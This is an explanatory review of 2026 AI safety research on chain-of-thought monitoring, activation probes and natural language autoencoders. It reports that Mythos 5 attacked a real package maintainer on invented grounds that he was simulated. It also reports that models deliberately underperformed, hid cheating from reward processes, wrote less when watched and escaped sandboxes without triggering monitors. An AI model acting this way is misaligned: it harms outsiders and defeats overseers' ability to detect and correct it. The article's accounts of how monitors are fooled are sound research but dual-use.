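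When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project as bait. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file isn't evidence that the maintainer was invented. In 34% of answers, the model argued that an exercise must have a reliable solution and that its designers must therefore control the maintainer. This assumes that the solution was to attack the maintainer. In 12%, the model treated the 2026 date as a sign of simulation, although the year was correct.

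Every invalid argument the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either. The researchers compiled their list from arguments they had already seen, which could make it better at finding errors that favor simulation, but they report seeing no clearly invalid argument that he was real.

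They also questioned the model after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid reasons. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in these runs and judged that in 18 of them the evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise, in 1 it pointed towards a link, and in 6 it pointed neither way.

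Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends on how the question was worded, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

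AISI also found that, depending on the model, 15 to 45% of the replays with summarised reasoning contained text refusing to continue. The researchers think the refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An overseer who saw only the summary might have wrongly concluded that the agent had objected to the attack.

### The search for a cause, and newer models

Anthropic looked for the source of the bias in training. Mild forms of biased reasoning became rarer as Mythos 5 trained, falling from 3.4% of attempts early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late. The simplest explanation for the bias is that excuses tended to accompany success, which would have made them more common over training, as the Price equation predicts. The decline is evidence against a strong overall incentive of this kind. Training could still have encouraged excuses on particular tasks, because the average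 over many kinds of training could hide an increase there.

The most common excuse in training, at 42% of flagged attempts, was that the tests wouldn't check whether the model had broken a rule. Only 0.5% involved a claim that the situation wasn't real. Anthropic also found tasks, mostly involving mock websites, in which the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that it was in a simulation. These made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts. Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of training is simulated, and that this habit becomes dangerous on the real internet.

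Anthropic found no single root cause, but it thinks it was a mistake to omit from the final training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. AISI has a broader hypothesis, that training favoured reasoning whose conclusions help finish the task, regardless of the evidence. AISI acknowledges that its evidence is indirect, since it lacks detailed information about the training.

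Biased reasoning alone also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 stood out. In 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Several older models, including Opus 4.6, were more biased than Mythos 5 on this test. Yet in Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in only 21% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

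AISI ran its own wider test, with 100 simulated exercises in which the model could attack outsiders.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
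| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

The two columns measure different things, and in Anthropic's test an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space before finishing AISI's exercises, so its rate there may be too low. Later Claude models still did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests.

Evaluation awareness may explain part of the improvement. In only 2% of runs in AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. Newer Claude models did so much more often, and models that recognise such a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Recognising that the environment is simulated can also have the opposite effect, by making harmful actions seem acceptable. In Anthropic's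 version, every model that took severely harmful actions had correctly stated that something about the situation was fake.

Anthropic and AISI each published an assessment of the AISI incident on 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of training or evaluation awareness.

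METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is sharing its transcripts too. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it isn't an independent check on the transcripts.

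### Whether this was selective transparency

Selective transparency in the strict sense requires that a real state influences the decision, that this state is read accurately, that the reader is misled or steered, and that the selection exists because of its effect on the reader. The PyPI incident clearly meets only some of these conditions.

Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation was probably real in some sense. The model expressed it throughout the run, and when its tool results included an explicit statement that the host was real, it always abandoned its original route for publishing the package. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. But its contradictory answers can't all have been honest reports of what it believed, and the NLA signals leave open the possibility that it had doubts it didn't write down. The belief also affected the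 model's actions less than its reasoning suggested. It appeared in the reasoning for most actions, but when edited evidence made the model far more willing to write that its target might be real, it took about as many actions outside the exercise as with the original evidence. Encryption had a similar role in the billing example, where it took up most of the reasoning but had little effect on the decision.

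The monitor read the chain of thought correctly, but it treated the agent's claim about the world as a fact and reached the wrong verdict. Anthropic's researchers had made much the same mistake in July, when they took the reasoning as evidence of what the model believed.

There is little evidence that the reasoning took this form because of its effect on overseers. The strongest sign is that the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers called the answer private, up from 13%. But that experiment tested replies to a person, not the chain of thought that persuaded the monitor, and most of the private answers still didn't admit possible harm. Calling the answer private could also have raised the rate without the model tracking its audience, because people tend to express more doubts in private notes than in public statements, and models learn from both. Anthropic found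 no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence in any of its incidents.

Training could have selected for reassuring reasoning without any such attempt, but only if readers' reactions affected the reward, and neither investigation reports evidence that they did. Pressure to finish tasks is enough to explain why the model's mistakes favoured continuing. The incidents therefore fit biased reasoning better than selective transparency in the strict sense.

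A more direct test would be to vary what the model believes about who reads its chain of thought and see whether its claims about simulation change. If they stayed the same, hiding those claims from the monitor should keep working in cases like the PyPI incident. If they changed to match the reader's concerns, developers should expect future models to adapt to whatever the monitor reads next.

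## What written reasoning reveals, and how far a model can shape it

Anthropic's monitor did far better on the PyPI transcript without the chain of thought than with it, but seeing the reasoning usually helps. In OpenAI's late 2025 comparison, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. How long that advantage lasts depends on how much of what influences a model appears in its reasoning, and on how well the model can control what it writes there.

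### How researchers score a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each one, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. There are three types:

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
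| Process | Choose problems with only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose tasks where a grader can establish something about the result, such as cheating | Whether the result has that property |

The score, called g-mean², combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of innocent cases that it clears (the true negative rate, TNR). It is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

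g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose the billing agent's developer collects 200 runs and knows that the agent cheated in 50 of them. A monitor flags 40 of those 50 (0.8) and clears 135 of the other 150 (0.9), so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 150 of the 200 runs correctly but score 0 × 1 = 0, and one that flagged everything would also score 0. Flipping a coin would score 0.25.

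Intervention tests are harder to score, because nobody can see which individual answers the hint caused. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI deals with this. The researchers run the model 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. If the model answers B in 6 runs without the hint and 18 with it, the hint raised the rate from 20% to 60%, and it probably accounts for at least 12 of the 18 B answers. The monitor gets full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least two thirds of those 18 runs, no matter which ones.

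Even if a hint does nothing, chance will make B come up more often with it than without it in nearly half of all comparisons, and the original scoring kept all of those. The newer method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to trust and the rest to calculate the score. The hint in the example would usually pass, but one that raised the rate from 30% to 60% would narrowly fail, so the scores mostly describe strong influences.

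The correction removed an apparent collapse in monitorability that OpenAI had seen late in a training run, on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. The model had mostly stopped underperforming, and the old scoring penalised the monitor for failing to detect underperformance that wasn't there.

Critics who worked with the released tests objected in August 2026 that good scores don't show what monitors miss in real use. Intervention tests measure how well a model reports what affected its answer, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps, but neither measures whether a monitor would notice a harmful act. Outcome-property tests come closer to measuring this, but they need a reliable record of which runs were bad. One of them limits a program's length or speed so tightly that passing is supposed to require cheating. Models sometimes meet the limits without cheating,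 and a monitor that correctly reports no cheating then gets a lower score.

OpenAI acknowledges that each test covers a single aspect of the reasoning. The tests are also limited as a check on selective transparency, because all three types measure whether a reader can recover a particular fact from the text, but not whether the text gives that fact the right weight.

### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

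In the 2025 results, models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. More capable monitors also did better, and giving the monitor more computation helped most when it could read the reasoning. The main exception was a test of whether models say they are deferring to a user's opinion, where monitorability was very low.

Reinforcement learning seemed mostly harmless to monitorability, which rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that two runs can't rule out damage at larger scales.

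Model size mattered more. A larger network does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold, and compared models of different sizes at the same level of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the small model takes more computation and slightly lowers performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and at least one didn't fit the trend.

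Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, and it tended to leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared passages of similar length.

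On other tests, Astra's reasoning didn't reveal what had influenced its answers. In one, a health question came with the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale" for them, much as the models in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments argued for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A monitor reading the reasoning would conclude that Astra had judged the case on its merits. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, but an overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed those acknowledgments.

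In the coding tasks with impossible limits, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the limit. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment. Both descriptions may be true, since the code was restructured, but a reader would react to them differently.

Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from actions and answers alone, though some of that improvement came from quirks of the tests. With everything visible, Astra was still generally harder to monitor. Overseers outside the company may see less. When AISI tested Astra before release, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

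### Influences that go unmentioned

Whether an overseer can see what influenced a model's answer depends partly on whether they read the reasoning or the visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with six kinds of misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or leaked information. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

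| Where the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| In both | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

A reader with access to the reasoning would have found some trace of the hint in 88% of these cases, compared with 33% for a reader who saw only the answers. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 20% of Qwen3.5-27B's cases but 95% of Step-3.5-Flash's. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases, and none of those answers contained a word related to the hint.

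The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor, they mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the final answer in 59% of cases, and in neither in only 2%. When they followed leaked or unauthorised information, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 63% of cases. The reasoning-only rate was highest, at 72%, when models stuck to an earlier answer. Doing so doesn't look bad, so the models may not have been hiding only what does. Young suggests that training causes the omissions. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave suspicious-looking material out of that answer while keeping it in the reasoning, where it is useful.

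The percentages are rough. Young's search terms included common words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which can appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. A model could also mention a hint only to dismiss it, or follow it but describe it in words the search didn't include. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, although some models would have made the same mistake anyway. Changing the method can even change the ranking of the hints. In earlier work on the same data, Young used an AI judge instead of keywords and found that models reported the professor's hint least faithfully.

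Planted hints may also make models look more open about what influences them than they usually are. A sentence stating a professor's opinion is conspicuous and gives the model something specific to write about. A patient's sex is an ordinary fact in a medical record, and in the diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues, the reasoning almost never mentioned its influence. The billing agent's wish to finish tonight, if one can call it that, isn't in the prompt at all, and an influence that comes from training gives the model no sentence to quote.

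### When the monitor misreads an open statement

Even a full admission helps only if the monitor interprets it correctly. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model wrote that it was relying on a misleading hint in a question's metadata. The monitor judged this a reasonable use of the information provided.

In their experiments the more common mistake was to flag too much. They planted eight kinds of misleading cue in mathematics, science and ethics questions and tested six open models. Their measure of over-sensitivity multiplies two rates:

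Over-sensitivity = share of runs flagged × share of runs in which the model kept its original answer

For Qwen3-14B this came to 54.7%. Yang and colleagues interpret it as the share of runs that the monitor flagged even though the model had resisted the cue. That interpretation is exact only if the flags are independent of whether the model gave way, but a useful monitor's flags would depend on it. Suppose the model gives way in 20 of 100 runs and the monitor flags exactly those 20. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, although the monitor flagged no runs in which the model resisted.

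Even allowing for this flaw, the monitor did poorly. If two overall rates multiply to 54.7%, the events they measure must occur together in at least 48% of runs. So in about half of all runs or more, the monitor raised an alarm about a model that had stuck to its answer. Yang and colleagues think it reacted to local wording, such as a mention of the cue, instead of to what the model eventually did.

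A monitor like this penalizes openness. It flags a model that writes "the metadata points to B, but I shouldn't rely on that", but may not flag one that never mentions the metadata. If a developer then used the flags in training, or preferred models that raised fewer of them, it would select for reasoning that leaves such statements out.

Readers can also trust written reasoning too much, as Howe and Carroll's small monitor did when it accepted excuses. Models told to argue for a bad action can sway a monitor that reads their reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

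### Following instructions about what to write

In March 2026, models' ability to control their written reasoning looked like a minor problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain relevant words or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning passages that follow the instruction.

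The researchers tested 13 models, and scores for the leading ones ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores only slightly. An automated search for more effective prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new instructions.

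Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability. Longer reasoning and further training lowered the scores, and in one version of the open model OLMo 3, controllability fell by more than 90% during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. It described the test as an early warning and began reporting the results with each new model.

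By September the results had changed. The system card compares models on passages of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because long passages are harder to control. GPT-5.5 obeyed the instruction in 1.7% of these passages, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In one example, the models were told to alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to comply, but did not comply. Astra alternated its letters from the first word and got the right answer. Astra also obeyed more often than Sol in AISI's own test, in 93% of samples compared with 48%.

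Other developers' models may have had this ability earlier. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, but that nobody noticed because it came out before the test existed. The low range from March therefore described the models OpenAI tested, not necessarily the whole field.

OpenAI doesn't fully understand the increase. Astra became more controllable during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo had become less so. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning, and it doesn't attribute the increase to changes in the network's design. In its November study of the whole training process, OpenAI reported that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The second finding is plausible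 because such text can contain many examples of a model reasoning in a prescribed style, though OpenAI's summary doesn't give a mechanism.

### Working without written steps

A model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down has less need to control what it writes. Korbak and colleagues based much of their hope for monitoring on models needing to reason in writing, and that need has weakened quickly.

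Researchers measure how well a model reasons without written steps by making it answer mathematics problems immediately. They then estimate how long a strong student would need for the hardest problems the model can solve half the time. The estimate reflects the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model takes. AISI's estimates in the system card were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) accompanied a December technical report with updated figures. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on that study, puts Astra at about 40 minutes and every model tested before it at 6 minutes or less.

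The exact number is uncertain, and AISI warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. *Think Fast*, a separate set of tests that goes beyond mathematics, produced a broadly similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports only a range, 8 minutes to an hour and probably 15 to 40 minutes, because Astra solves nearly everything in the set. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

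OpenAI's November study found that models with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after their initial training could do more without written steps, and that some design changes also helped. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If the correlation holds, ordinary progress makes reasoning harder to monitor, because developers always try to lower perplexity. draganover also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. That would weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument, because information could return to earlier layers without passing through the text.

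However, when OpenAI gave Astra hidden extra tasks that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor with the full transcript detected them every time. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The danger is therefore greatest for misbehaviour that takes little thought, and deciding which true considerations to mention may take very little.

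Monitoring a model's actions instead of its reasoning can also miss misbehaviour. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total for Mythos 5.2. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

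### Awareness of being tested

All these measurements come from tests, and models increasingly write that they may be in one:

| Setting | Model | Runs with stated evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replays of internal coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's replays of internal coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
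| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| AISI's pre-release alignment test | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 96% |

The settings differ too much to compare results across organisations. OpenAI's replays start from real employees' conversations, and a possible test came up in only 0.76% of the original runs. Apollo's scenarios are artificial, and Astra's rate of mentioning a possible test rose to 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. In AISI's test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether its alignment was being evaluated in nearly every case. Good behaviour when a model suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, which is partly why Apollo declined to draw conclusions from Astra's low rate of misbehaviour.

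OpenAI tried to remove the problem by looking only at tasks where neither Astra nor Sol had written about a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This shows that stated awareness doesn't account for the improvement, but it can't rule out awareness that Astra didn't write down. Astra writes less than Sol and controls its text better, so the absence of a statement is weaker evidence that it was unaware than it was for earlier models.

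A rising rate is also ambiguous, because models might be recognising more tests, or recognising the same number and writing about it more often. OpenAI tracks a related category, reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, and warns that it may not stay legible in the chain of thought. If it stops being legible, the published rate will fall, and readers could mistake that for progress.

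### Omitting on instruction and choosing what to emphasise

Most evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning comes from tests in which researchers told them to. In its December tests, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, AISI limits this finding to explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do this in real use. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly all for Sol.

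A few results come closer to unprompted selection. In one experiment OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, because it seldom did so by itself. When the researchers also told Astra that a monitor read its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks of a kind that it had always caught before. A monitor with the full transcript still caught all of them. In the test of deliberate underperformance, the same kind of notice made no clear difference. So Astra sometimes reveals less because it knows its reasoning is being read, but this depends on the task, and the researchers had ordered the bad behaviour.

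Training can also lead a model to omit things from its reasoning without being instructed to. Cheng quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which the process that rewarded the model could see its reasoning. By the end, signs of cheating in the solutions had increased by 26%, while words associated with cheating had fallen by 61% in the text. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the reward process, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The reward process's reaction to the reasoning therefore shaped what the model wrote, an effect that neither investigation of Mythos 5 could find.

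The effect isn't inevitable. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, then investigated and found that this had probably done little harm to monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

All of these experiments measure whether written reasoning leaves something out. The billing agent left nothing out, but it wrote most about encryption. None of the studies described here has measured whether models emphasize some true considerations over others to suit a reader without being told to.

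A model that scores low on keeping a topic out of its reasoning could still mislead its overseers through emphasis, which is easier, especially when the reasoning is long. Suppose a model forgets its aim in 2% of the sentences it writes. If it has to avoid a topic completely, it will succeed in 36% of 50-sentence passages (0.98⁵⁰), but in only about one in 24,000 passages of 500 sentences. If it only has to give 60% of its sentences to a topic such as encryption, the same lapses reduce that share to about 59%, however long the passage is.

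Emphasis is also harder to score, because a tester needs to know how much each consideration affected an agent's decisions. She could count the sentences the agent writes about encryption for different readers, but she would also have to show that its decisions hadn't changed in the same way. An agent that writes more about privacy for a privacy reviewer, and then protects privacy more carefully, isn't misleading anyone.

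It may be possible to train models to write more useful reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes rewarding a chain of thought for how much information it carries about the model's output, without using a monitor that the model could learn to please. This reward restored some monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models that the researchers hadn't degraded. The reward should discourage a long passage on encryption that appears whatever the agent decides, because the passage doesn't help a reader predict the decision. But if the agent praises the encryption always and only when it is about to ship a change, the passage predicts the decision perfectly and earns the reward, even if the agent is really shipping the change because the ticket closes tonight.

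## What probes and activation readers pick up, and how far a model can shape it

An overseer who doubts an agent's written reasoning can inspect its activations, which the network computes whether or not it writes anything down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also gives the growth in unwritten reasoning as one reason Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, now do more safety work that should produce results within 18 months.

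These tools need access to the model's neural network. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations, and that the investigators couldn't even question the main model involved.

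### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. To build a probe for card data, researchers collect these lists from texts that they have labelled as involving card data or not. If h is one list, training looks for a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b that make

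p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for texts with card data and close to 0 for the rest. The term w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose the billing agent's activations contained only two numbers, the first for how close it is to closing the ticket and the second for how much card data is involved. Training might produce w = (0, 4) and b = −4. An activation of (1, 2) then gives a total of 4 and a p of 98%, while (1, 0.5) gives a total of −2 and a p of 12%.

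Researchers test the probe on texts that weren't in its training data. They often pair every text that has the property with every text that lacks it, and count how often the probe ranks the one with the property higher. If the probe gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three texts with card data, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three without, it gets eight of the nine pairs right and scores 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

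Probes for deception did very well on this measure in early 2025. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained them on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using examples such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 on more realistic test scenarios, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. When the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary chats would trigger an alarm, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

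The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. Rare events are hard to catch without many false alarms, even with a probe this good. If 20 of 10,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 19 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 119 alarms, about 100 of them false.

More recent probes target particular kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) and that probes can detect it in real time and at scale. But Henry notes that training can weaken probes.

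### Whether the state drives the decision

A probe shows that someone can work out a property from an activation, but the network may make no use of that property. Suppose later layers of the billing agent turn the same two numbers into a decision by computing

3 × (ticket) + 0.2 × (card data)

and the agent ships the change if the result is above 2. With the activation (1, 2), the result is 3.4 and the change ships. If researchers set the card-data number to zero, the result is still 3.0 and the change ships anyway. If they set the ticket number to zero, the result falls to 0.4 and the agent holds the change back. The probe was right to report card data, but card data hardly mattered.

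Researchers can't tell from a probe's score, however high, whether the model uses the pattern the probe detects. They have to intervene, as Li and colleagues did when they removed a probe's pattern from the activations and checked whether the model's verdict changed.

A probe may also have learned something that merely accompanied the property in its training texts. Henry, who builds probes for concepts, cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which a neuron seemed to encode one simple concept until the researchers tried a different dataset. Henry would first test whether a probe still works when the prompt or the task changes, but hasn't yet run that test on language models.

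### How an NLA learns to describe activations

A natural language autoencoder describes what it finds in a model's activations, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, as they must with a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two copies of the model to be read. One copy, the verbaliser, takes a single activation and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

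An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from deep inside a network as input. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be processing at the end of each. They trained both copies on those guesses before reconstruction training.

They measure the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

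FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. NLAs scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on the guesses, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when finished.

Some of what the descriptions mention influences the model. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA described a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". They then edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

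NLAs have also helped with a harder problem, in which an AI auditor had to find the motive behind a model's dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to do whatever it believed its grader would score highly, and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA, without seeing any of the training data, and less than 3% of the time without one.

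### What the rebuilding test guarantees

A high FVE guarantees that a description contains information the reconstructor can use, but not that the description is true as a human reader would understand it. Because the two copies train together, they could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

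However, many of the statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA when it described ordinary texts:

| What the claim was about | Share of claims that were right |
|---|---|
| The theme of the text | 64% |
| A named person or thing | 28% |
| A specific detail | 24% |

The NLA correctly described one text as being about Korean historical records, but it also named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A reader can catch such errors by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking, which is the kind of claim an overseer most wants to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. They also confirm important findings by other methods.

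*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the initial guesses matter. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one starting from Claude's best guesses and the other from guesses in which they had told Claude to make every statement false.

| | Honest guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
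| Accurate claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA ended up rebuilding activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were wrong. Reconstruction training also made the first NLA less accurate.

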